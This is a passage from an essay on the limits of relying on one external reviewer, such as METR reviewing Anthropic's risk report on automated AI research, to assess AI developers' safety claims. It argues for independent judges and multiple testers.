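A single reviewer can also see confidential evidence that a company could never show everybody, and can't assume that somebody else is doing the checking, as an AI agent in a team of nine can. METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk from automated research was low, but says that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders could send their objections to such a reviewer, who would discard the repetitions and raise the good ones with the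 developer.

This is a persuasive case for having at least one competent reviewer with full access, and for spending more on that reviewer than on another round of public comment. That reviewer might well be enough for the narrow question of whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusion.

But METR based its October review only on the internal risk report and called the review relatively lightweight. METR couldn't have learned from that report what happened in AISI's 43 runs, because Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed those transcripts when it published. A better-funded METR could run such tests itself, and its new access should help. But it would still run only the tests it thought of, on evidence that Anthropic chose to collect, and its staff might share some of Anthropic's assumptions. A second tester helps for the same reason a second vote does, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes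 as the first.

The reviewer also can't settle whether it is itself independent. If Gyges says that METR is too close to Anthropic, METR can disclose its ties, as it did, but somebody else has to judge whether they matter. The natural judge would be a third party that neither Anthropic nor METR had chosen.

A reviewer also can't decide for other people how much risk is acceptable. METR can say that the risk is probably low, but that the evidence is too weak to be confident. Anthropic and the nonprofits could both agree with that review and still disagree about what to do, since Anthropic may think it is good enough to continue while the nonprofits may think it is a good reason to stop.
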